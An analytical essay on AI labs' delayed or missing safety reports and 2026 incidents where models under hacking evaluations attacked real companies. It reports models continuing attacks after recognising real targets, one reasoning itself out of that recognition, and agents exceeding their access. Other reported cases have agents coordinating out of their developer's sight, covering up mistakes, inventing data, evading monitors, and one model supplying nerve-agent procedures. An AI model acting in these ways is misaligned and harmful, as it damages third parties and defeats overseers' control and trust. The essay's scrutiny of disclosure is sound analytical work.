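xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Rivals objected to the missing system card, and xAI's adviser, Dan Hendrycks, insisted that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

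xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after the model's launch. In it, the company named biology as its area of highest concern. It had tested the model without safeguards and compared some of the results with those of human experts.

| Test | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in biology lab procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 44–47% | 38.4% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 60–71% | 22.1% |

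The ranges cover the two versions of Grok 4, one for business customers and one for the public. xAI pointed out that a high score shows an ability that could help with weapons, not necessarily a higher risk. It had still added filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. In July, Samuel Marks of Anthropic had wondered whether xAI's results would require extra safeguards, and xAI evidently decided that they did.

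xAI did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities. It explained that governments restrict the relevant information and closely monitor nuclear materials, so it did not expect AI models to help much. For those two dangers, the missing report did mean missing tests.

The timing of the biology tests is less certain. xAI did not state in the card that it had run them before releasing Grok 4. Two cards later, in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it wrote that it had evaluated that model "prior to release". A reader using the propaganda analysts' method would notice the difference, but two documents are too few to establish a habit. Hendrycks' statement is better evidence, because he made it a month before the card came out. The card's reference list names him as a co-author of the virology test, so he was well placed to know whether xAI had used it. xAI probably had at least some of the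 biology results in July and did not publish them.

xAI appears to have added safeguards to Grok 4 after releasing it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog written about two weeks after the card, says the model had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. In the card, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests. About a week after the card was published, the blogger asked the model for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin, and it complied. By the time of the post, it refused. The blogger could not reconcile the earlier response with xAI's figure and suggested that the company's test questions might have been unrealistically easy to recognise as harmful. One person's informal test cannot establish an overall refusal rate, but it shows that Grok 4 answered at least one obviously dangerous request.

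The blogger also noticed that xAI had edited the card. The original version named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as the outside tester that found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at hacking. A day or two later, xAI removed the name but kept the finding and left the "last updated" date unchanged. The blogger did not know why. The institute might have objected to the description or not wanted to be named. Readers can no longer tell from the card who ran the test.

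It was normal for xAI at the time to release a model without a system card. The Future of Life Institute found no relevant card for the previous model, Grok 3, when it compared seven companies in July 2025. xAI would probably have omitted the card whatever its tests had found, so the omission was almost no evidence about whether it had found something worrying (a likelihood ratio close to 1). xAI did have a result that it considered worrying, but outsiders could not have learned this from the missing card.

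xAI soon showed that it would publish an unflattering number. The week after it adopted its safety framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above the framework's limit of 50%. According to the same blog post, xAI printed the figure without directly acknowledging the breach and argued that it mattered little for a coding tool. This makes a lack of publishing habits a more plausible explanation for the July silence than a determination to hide bad scores.

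xAI has since published system cards more routinely. *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August 2026, and five days later xAI corrected its results on four tests, including those for self-harm and dishonesty. The changelog in *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists the corrections but gives neither the old figures nor the cause of the errors. If they were honest mistakes, xAI itself had the wrong results for those five days. At least five xAI models have now had cards, so by Laplace's rule the chance that xAI would omit the next one for innocent reasons is about one in seven. A missing card from xAI would therefore mean considerably more now than it did in July 2025.

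### Are rivals reliable critics?

A rival's employee has a motive to make another lab look careless, so their criticism can be much weaker evidence of carelessness than a neutral expert's. Suppose a neutral expert publicly criticises 60% of careless launches and 10% of careful ones, which gives the criticism a likelihood ratio of 6. A rival might criticise 80% of the careless launches but also 40% of the careful ones, which gives a ratio of only 2. If a reader starts from even odds, the neutral expert's criticism raises the probability of carelessness to 86%, and the rival's raises it to 67%.

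This discount matters only for claims that readers have to take on trust. Anyone could confirm that Grok 4 had no system card, so it made no difference that Barak worked for OpenAI and Marks for Anthropic. Readers could also check Barak's claim that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, and the blogger's sarin request later produced the same kind of answer. His doubt about xAI's safety training was also fair, since the public record did not settle the question.

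They made mistakes when they went beyond this. Marks was right that xAI had published no findings, but if Hendrycks was right about the tests, Marks was wrong to single out xAI for doing nothing to assess safety. According to Al-Sibai, Barak listed DeepSeek among the labs that customarily publish safety evaluations, but the Future of Life Institute found none in DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model. Both mistakes made xAI look more unusual than it was, which could reflect either a competitor's bias or hasty writing.

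Marks also acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had at least tested the models whose cards came late. This remark deserves somewhat more trust than his criticism of xAI, because Anthropic competes with Google and OpenAI and he had no commercial reason to defend them. But it also helped his case against xAI by sharpening the contrast.

Hendrycks was not neutral either, since he advised xAI and had a reason to defend it, but his claim has held up reasonably well. Bankston did not work for a competitor, but one of his two explanations for Google's sparse model card was wrong and the other remains unproven. Rivals' researchers reliably identified what was missing but, like everyone else outside the lab, were much less reliable about why.

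### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download it. The accompanying 22-page report contained no safety evaluations. In its July comparison, the Future of Life Institute entered "None" for R1 in all four of its categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and scheming against human control.

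Because R1 was public, outsiders could test it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. It called this unsurprising for a model without extensive safety training, and found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than the earlier DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek's own results came out eight months after the model, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the report on 17 September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). By then users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In a revised version of the original report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o,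 and acknowledged that users could trick it into producing plans for making explosives.

DeepSeek had asked its own models and several competitors' models 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, and had used another AI model to judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers | With DeepSeek's added filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 5.3% |
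| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | – |

The outside researchers were therefore right that R1 was less safe than V3. The filter, a separate system that checks conversations for risky content, makes a large difference, but someone who downloads R1 and runs it without such a filter gets the model in the first column. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critical commentary, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that it used only static tests, whereas malicious users actively look for ways to attack a model.

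At least part of this evaluation took place after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek took some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April, and one of the models compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was not available until February. The company could have tested R1 on its own questions before the release and added the comparisons later, but it gave no dates that would show this.

The published tests mostly measure how often R1 gives an unsafe answer about matters such as crime, discrimination or self-harm. The Future of Life Institute had been looking for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as how much R1 could help someone build a biological weapon, and the published tests do not measure that. The institute's "None" was therefore still a fair description of the public record on dangerous capabilities after September.

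DeepSeek may have run dangerous-capability tests without publishing the results. A person familiar with the matter said it had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025). The newspaper added that Chinese companies do not announce such findings, so the absence of a published result is weak evidence about any one company. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, repeat the newspaper's report and note that the evaluation's scope and timing are unknown. If the source was right, DeepSeek had unpublished results by September, but it may not have had them when it released R1 in January.

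### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI released Deep Research early in 2025 and published its system card weeks later. The card shows that OpenAI evaluated the model. The evidence that it did so before the release is Marks' remark that the companies with late cards had at least done the testing. Marks did not work at OpenAI, so his remark is second-hand, but it fits an ordinary publishing delay better than a missing evaluation.

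In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had shown some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have considered the model unsafe to release. They therefore considered it unknown whether GPT-4.1's risks exceeded that level.

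OpenAI's explanation has some merit. If o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at everything relevant to building a weapon, and o3 is not dangerous, GPT-4.1 probably isn't either. But a model can be better on many benchmarks without being better at everything relevant, and the argument does not cover safeguards. A weaker model that never refuses can help a criminal more than a stronger one that usually refuses. The explanation also leaves unclear whether OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 and did not publish the results, or relied on the comparison with o3 and ran very few tests.

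In the same week, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it would assess before a release. If a later OpenAI card has no section on persuasion, this is the most likely reason.

### How often a missing report meant missing tests

| Release | Missing at launch | What came out later | Tests before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | All safety results | General safety results after eight months | Unknown |
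| Deep Research, early 2025 | System card | Card after some weeks | Probably, according to a rival's researcher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | System card | Short card after three weeks, dangerous-capability results within about six | General safety yes, according to Google; dangerous capabilities unclear |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | System card | OpenAI declined to publish one | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, version of 6 May 2025 | Most dangerous-capability results | Google marked them "N/A" | Only some cybersecurity tests |
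| Grok 4, July 2025 | System card | Card after six weeks | Some, according to xAI's adviser; none for radiological or nuclear risks |

The table contains no confirmed case of a lab releasing a model without any safety testing. It contains two confirmed cases of labs skipping particular tests, both disclosed by the labs themselves. For Deep Research, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, someone has vouched that at least some testing was done before release. Even if these three cases were reliable, independent and randomly chosen, they would prove little, because three out of three would still turn up 12.5% of the time if only half of all labs with missing reports had tested beforehand.

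The cases whose story later came out are also not a random sample. A lab that tested before release has results it can publish later, and a lab that did not can still run tests after release and publish those. Suppose 20 labs each release a model without a report, and only 10 of them tested beforehand. Eight of those 10 eventually publish their results. Of the 10 that had not tested, four run tests after release and publish the results, and six never publish anything. Outsiders now have 12 late reports, all containing test results, and could easily conclude that a missing report hardly ever means missing tests, even though half of the labs released their models untested.

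In the same example, eight labs never publish, and six of those had not tested. An observer who initially put the chance that a lab had skipped its tests at 50% should raise it to 75% if no report ever appears. A report that never comes is stronger evidence of missing tests than one that comes late. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever labs that have tested are more likely to publish eventually than labs that haven't. Few people follow up on missing reports. The Future of Life Institute also found no dangerous-capability tests for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, but GLM-4 received far less attention than Grok 4.

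A published model card can be almost as uninformative as a missing one. In its Llama 4 card, Meta reported that experts had designed tests for chemical, biological and other weapons, but according to the institute it gave no details or numbers. The card was about as informative as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which named the dangerous-capability tests but gave no results.

These cases are much better evidence about publishing. When a lab releases a model before its safety report, outsiders can see directly that it did not treat publication as a condition of release, and a good test result published later does not change that. The late reports from Google and xAI also contained findings that users would have wanted at launch, including an early warning about cyberattacks and virology scores far above those of human experts. The labs could settle whether they already had those findings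 at launch by printing the date of each test beside its result.

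## One testing failure, four labs and four dates of disclosure

The late system cards rarely show when a lab ran its tests, but the dates are much clearer for a group of security incidents in 2026. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that AI labs hire to test their models' hacking abilities, was evaluating models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google when some of the models broke into the systems of real companies. The public learned about the four labs' incidents on four different days over seven weeks. These dates make it possible to measure the disclosure lag, the time between a lab learning of an event and the public learning of it, and to check how much a reader could have inferred from each lab's silence while it lasted.

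### How models in a simulation reached real companies

Irregular gave the models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that their public products use, to test what the models could do without them. Both labs' models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left the connection open. One of Irregular's fictional target companies also shared its name with a real one, and some models attacked the real company.

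These cases were rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six such runs among the 141,006 reviewed, about one in 23,500. They affected three organisations, and in the most serious incident the model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reported that the problem arose in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The models were supposed to be hacking, so their logs were full of attacks, and the few against real targets were hard to pick out.

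### When the labs knew and when the public did

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had found all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident in a statement on 4 August, writing that Irregular had notified it on 29 July. OpenAI added that Irregular had also told it about related incidents at other labs, which the statement did not name.

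Meta followed on 5 August, but only after The Information had reported the incident from unnamed sources. Meta confirmed it later the same day, according to The News. (Fortune (2026) places The Information's report on a Thursday, which would be 6 August, but Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator who wrote to Meta about the incident, cites Reuters and Guardian articles from 5 August.)

Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

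| Lab | Earliest incident | Lab learned | Public learned | Disclosure lag | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days | Its own review, after OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days | Notice from Irregular, after Anthropic had gone public |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July | 5 August | About a week | Press report |
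| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | About seven weeks | Press report |

The "late July" entries for Meta and Google come from Irregular, which said on 18 September that it had told the relevant developers about the breaches in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. That account must be incomplete, because Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular. Blunt Rochester asked Meta to state by 7 September exactly when it had first detected the activity.

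Sources also differ on when the incidents began. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dated them to May, which is right for Google. Anthropic, the better source on its own models, dated its earliest incidents to April. Irregular may have tested different labs' models in different months.

Most of Anthropic's delay came before the lab knew about the incidents. The first happened in April, and Anthropic discovered it 12 to 16 weeks later, on 24 July. It published six days after that. By then it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A law requiring labs to report the incidents they know about would not have shortened the time before discovery.

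### What Google's silence was worth

Suppose an observer gave any particular lab an even chance of being affected. An unaffected lab had nothing to announce, so it would almost certainly have stayed silent. For an affected lab, the record of these four labs gives the chance of silence at each stage.

| Period | Affected labs whose incidents were not yet public | Chance that a silent lab was affected |
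|---|---|---|
| Before 30 July | 4 of 4 | 50% |
| 30 July to 3 August | 3 of 4 | 43% |
| 4 August | 2 of 4 | 33% |
| 5 August to 17 September | 1 of 4 | 20% |

Before Anthropic's review, the labs' silence was not evidence, because they apparently didn't know about the break-ins. In the first days of August, their silence was still only weak evidence, since a lab that had just learned of an incident would need time to investigate it and warn the victims.

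At the end of August, Google was the only one of the four labs whose incidents were still undisclosed. With a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the observer's estimate for Google falls from 50% to 20%, yet Google did have incidents. One such case does not discredit the method, because one in five events given a 20% probability should happen. But anyone who rounded the 20% down to "Google was not affected" was wrong. Google's silence in the six weeks after 5 August should not have lowered the estimate further, because no other affected lab disclosed anything in that time.

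The figure of 1/4 also depends on hindsight. An observer in August knew of three affected labs, and only because the incidents at all three were public. Counting only known cases therefore always suggests that affected labs never stay silent. Applied to those three cases, Laplace's rule gives the next affected lab a one-in-five chance of staying silent, and the estimate for Google becomes 17%.

The 1/4 figure also doesn't measure the labs' own candour, because Meta spoke only after The Information had published. Two of the four labs spoke before a newspaper exposed them, so 1/2 is a better estimate of how often an affected lab will stay silent when no reporter has found out. Using 1/2 lowers the estimate only to 33%. Even OpenAI's statement was not wholly spontaneous, because Anthropic had already named Irregular in public and reporters were likely to ask Irregular's other customers.

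Four cases are too few to give a precise rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for one silent lab out of four runs from about 1% to 81%, which would put the estimate for Google anywhere between about 1% and 45%. Even that range assumes that the labs decided independently, but each could see what the earlier ones had done. All four are in the sample because they had incidents, so we can't use them to estimate how often testing goes wrong, and the starting figure of 50% is a guess. If there is a fifth affected lab that nobody has exposed, counting it would raise the estimate from 20% to 29%. When Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, spoke about the incidents on 3 November, Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* still listed only the original four.

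Google's reason for not making the incidents public was that its models had done no damage to the three companies, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. Google had made sure that the companies knew, and it told Bloomberg, The Business Times' source, that it had notified the authorities.

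Google also said that its model had stopped in all three cases. One of Anthropic's models continued its attack in four runs after recognising in its written reasoning that the target was real. If both accounts are accurate, the lab that stayed silent did not have the worst news, contrary to what unraveling predicts. Google's behaviour looks more like that of the companies whose filings named AI incidents mainly when there was a visible cost or a lawsuit. If a lab reports only incidents that caused damage, outsiders who read its silence about near misses as the worst possible news will overestimate the harm.

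### The clue in the customer list

Observers in August could have done better than 20% by asking who else used the same supplier. By 7 August the press was covering the shared vendor itself, as in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026) noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed Google's absence too, and joked on 6 August that it needed to catch up on accidentally attacking other companies.

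A reporter then asked Irregular whether the fault had affected any other clients. A spokesperson declined to say, citing the continuing investigation, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

Google's use of a vendor whose tests had gone wrong for three other customers justified a higher starting estimate. If an observer chose 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, Google's silence would have lowered it to 43% instead of 20%. Irregular's refusal to answer was weak evidence in the other direction, since companies under scrutiny often refuse to answer anything. If Irregular would have declined the question 90% of the time when another client was affected and 60% of the time when none was, the ratio is 1.5, and the estimate rises from 43% to 53%. These inputs are invented, but they show that knowing which vendor a lab uses could outweigh a month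 of silence.

Irregular's own account, published later in August, made the inference harder. It said Irregular had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". Readers could reasonably conclude that no other customer was involved, but Google had not yet commented. Perhaps Irregular did not count Google as relevant, or knew that Google did not plan to comment. But further down, the account said the timing was meant to let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures.

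Irregular also described a model that had strayed to a site with a name similar to the fictional target's and found publicly posted login details. Nothing in Anthropic's or OpenAI's account quite matches this, although Meta had published so little that the model could have been Meta's. In September Google described something similar. In two of its three cases, its model had searched for the fictional company's name and found other companies' login details in public repositories. Before then, a reader who tried to match each incident in Irregular's account to a lab's statement would have had one left over, which would have been a reason to ask about Google again, though far from proof.

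### Four failures or one

The incidents at the four labs shared one cause, a faulty test environment, but the first reports made it look as if one lab after another was losing control of its models. In her letter of 7 August, Blunt Rochester saw "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although she also described Irregular's mistake. By 10 August, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributed those three labs' cases to the single environment. Irregular confirmed on 18 September that Google's case belonged with them. Constantin concluded that the shared cause made this a story about managing suppliers, not about what models can do, as it would have been if four labs had lost control independently.

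This is another case of counting one signal several times. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that labs in general cannot contain the models they test, and that each lab's incident is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false. Four independent incidents would have a combined likelihood ratio of 16 and raise the probability to 80%. If one supplier's mistake caused all four, the ratio is closer to 2 and the probability rises to only about 33%.

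The labs' accounts add up to eight break-ins at companies or other organisations: three each for Anthropic and Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The number of separate victims is probably lower, because Irregular wrote that several customers' models had attacked the same real company, the one that shared its name with a fictional target.

Irregular went further, arguing that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that its three incidents each took place in a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also noted that Irregular had given no dates or other details that outsiders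 could check. Irregular gave no total number of incidents, only terms such as "a handful". In November Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, but Bloomberg noted that he had still disclosed few technical details.

The supplier's mistake explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why nobody at the labs noticed for months. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could both have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran, or reviewed the records more thoroughly. If the other three labs had no better monitoring, all four shared this weakness, but outsiders know too little about the arrangements at Meta and Google to be sure.

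The open connection also does not explain what the models did once there were signs that their targets were real. Of Anthropic's three models, the oldest, Opus 4.7, carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

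Tests at the UK AI Security Institute provide evidence on the models' behaviour that does not depend on Irregular. The institute deliberately gave models internet access but did not specify how they could use it. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's boundaries. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved another lab's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. The institute detected the activity on 28 July and disclosed it seven days later, on 4 August. Unlike Irregular, it published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection.

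### When someone else discloses first

The attack on Hugging Face became public in the opposite order, because the victim noticed it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the recorded activity ran from 9 to 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

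OpenAI's disclosure lag in this case is uncertain because there are two accounts of when it knew. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two teams made contact. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* said that, according to OpenAI itself, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff had seen something odd without realising what it was. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks, but no court has tested its claims.

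OpenAI's silence before it had traced the attack is not evidence about its candour either way. Its prompt announcement afterwards is only modest evidence of openness, because the attack was already public and Hugging Face was investigating. Anthropic's decision to publish is stronger evidence, because its victims had noticed nothing and it could more easily have stayed silent.

A single date can also give a false impression of how quickly a lab disclosed an incident, because different facts may come out at different times. Anyone measuring the lag has to specify which fact they mean. OpenAI named its models on 21 July. On 28 July it added that they had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services during the attack. By early August, according to Fortune, its researchers had said the models used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge.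 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, said the models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

Another incident took much longer to become public, between 12 and 16 weeks. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, and the public heard from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI therefore knew for at least 13 days before the public did, but these dates don't show when it first found out. It may have known in June and said nothing for more than two months, or it may have found the access while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack and waited perhaps a few weeks.

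On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity comparable in severity or scale to the Hugging Face incident. That statement was compatible with the Medicare incident, because access to a statistics portal is much less serious than an attack on a whole platform. An observer in August who overlooked the qualification might have taken the Hugging Face announcement as a sign that OpenAI had disclosed its serious incidents.

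### How much remains under review

All of these incidents eventually became public, so they are a poor guide to the ones that have not. According to Mother Jones, Axios reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors and guardrails. Axios's sources said that most of the results were not public and that the behaviour was not known to have caused tangible harm. Fladgate's summary of the report, which relies on the same anonymous sources, lists behaviour ranging from evading monitoring to escaping test environments.

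If the report is right, these two labs almost certainly have undisclosed incidents, so silence about minor ones has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Outsiders need to know how serious the undisclosed incidents are rather than whether they exist. A total in the tens of thousands is little help, because it may include many trivial events and because a lab that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than a lab that hardly looks.

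OpenAI began to report some of this behaviour more systematically on 16 September, when it announced that it would investigate and publish cases of misalignment. Mother Jones counted six such cases in the company's recent disclosures. Models had covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. The following week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It did not consider any of this a breach.

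Such a scheme can make later silence more informative. A lab that publishes events it does not regard as breaches has a lower threshold for disclosure than Google, whose test is whether there was damage, so outsiders have more reason to expect it to report a real breach. But silence is more informative only if outsiders know which incidents the lab has committed to publishing and how soon. Without a stated rule, a month without reports could mean that the models behaved well, that investigations were unfinished, or that someone decided the cases were not interesting enough.

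California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, allows a rare comparison of what a lab made public with what it told investigators. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. These were not 80 successful attacks, and the allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab had found.

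If the figures are right, about two thirds of these incidents were not public. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance of a particular loss of control at OpenAI, and finds no public report of it, should lower the estimate only to about 40%. That share depends heavily on the definition of an incident. Measured against even 10,000 of the events that Axios described, 27 public reports would be about 0.3%, and finding no report would barely change the observer's estimate.

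## Release dates, delays and withheld models

A lab can keep an incident private for months, but everyone can see when it doesn't release a model it promised. People who follow the labs often suspect that a late model did something alarming in testing. How strongly they should suspect this depends on how often labs miss release dates for other reasons.

Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary lab, and its competitors plan 100 releases, and that 20 of the models have a serious safety finding. Ordinary problems delay 40% of all releases, whatever the safety tests found. Safety findings delay half of the affected models that would otherwise have been on time. Of the 20 models with a finding, eight are late for ordinary reasons and six because of the finding. Of the other 80, 32 are late. Learning that a model is late therefore raises the probability that it has a serious finding from 20% to 30%, a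 likelihood ratio of 1.75. But findings caused only six of the 46 delays, or 13%, so a late model is more than twice as likely to have a serious finding as to be late because of one.

### What each cause would leave behind

The possible causes of a delay tend to have different side effects, and outsiders can look for them.

| Cause | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|
| Safety finding | The lab later adds safeguards, limits who can use the model or retrains its behaviour. |
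| Weak performance | The lab retrains the model, releases smaller ones in the meantime or skips to the next version. |
| Scarce computing power | Existing customers also face usage limits, higher prices or waiting lists. |
| Cost | The lab charges a high price or sells only a smaller version. |
| Product strategy | The new date matches a conference or a rival's launch, and the product may have a new name or extra features. |
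| Government order | The model disappears suddenly, and officials confirm the order. |
| Litigation | Court filings mention the model, or the lab withholds it only in certain places. |

Several causes can operate at once. A lab that is short of chips, for example, may also take longer over its safety tests.

The lab's own explanation for delaying or withholding a model is also evidence, and an unflattering explanation deserves more trust, other things being equal. A lab has less reason to falsely blame poor performance, which would mean admitting that it is falling behind, than to falsely blame safety, which makes it look responsible.

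### Gemini 3.5 Pro and poor coding

In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it did not. In mid-July, people claiming inside knowledge predicted that the model would launch within 48 hours and said that it had beaten its main rivals in internal tests, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*. A day later, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule.

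Google reportedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was weak at coding. According to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, Google had added programming examples to the training data in late June, found the improvement disappointing and gone back to training. Google said in its statement that it was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners, and mentioned neither coding nor safety. Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, says coding was only part of the reason for the delay, and 华尔街见闻 also cites bureaucracy, a shortage of computing power and the loss of talented staff.

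Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 4% on the day of the news, so Google is unlikely to have chosen this story to hide a dangerous test result. The story came from unnamed insiders and could be incomplete, but other evidence supports it. In July the model appeared for about half an hour on Arena, a public site where people compare models, which would have been an odd place for a model that Google considered dangerous. By August, Google ranked eighth among labs on a widely used index of model performance, according to SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm. 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved the model and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap.

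### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not intend to make the model generally available. Only selected organisations could use it, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The model's hacking abilities had attracted attention from Wall Street and government officials.

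Fear of misuse would explain the restriction, but so would a shortage of chips. Anthropic's choice of customers favours fear of misuse, because a lab that was only short of chips would be more likely to sell access to whoever paid most than to build a cybersecurity programme around the model. The same explanation fits Anthropic's public release in June of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with new safeguards against high-risk uses. Anthropic may also have gained computing power in the meantime, so a shortage could have been a second reason for the restriction.

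Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from every customer, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone. Someone who knew only about the withdrawal might have concluded that Anthropic had discovered a danger it had missed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued it. The official had no reason to protect Anthropic's reputation, so there is little doubt about the cause of the withdrawal.

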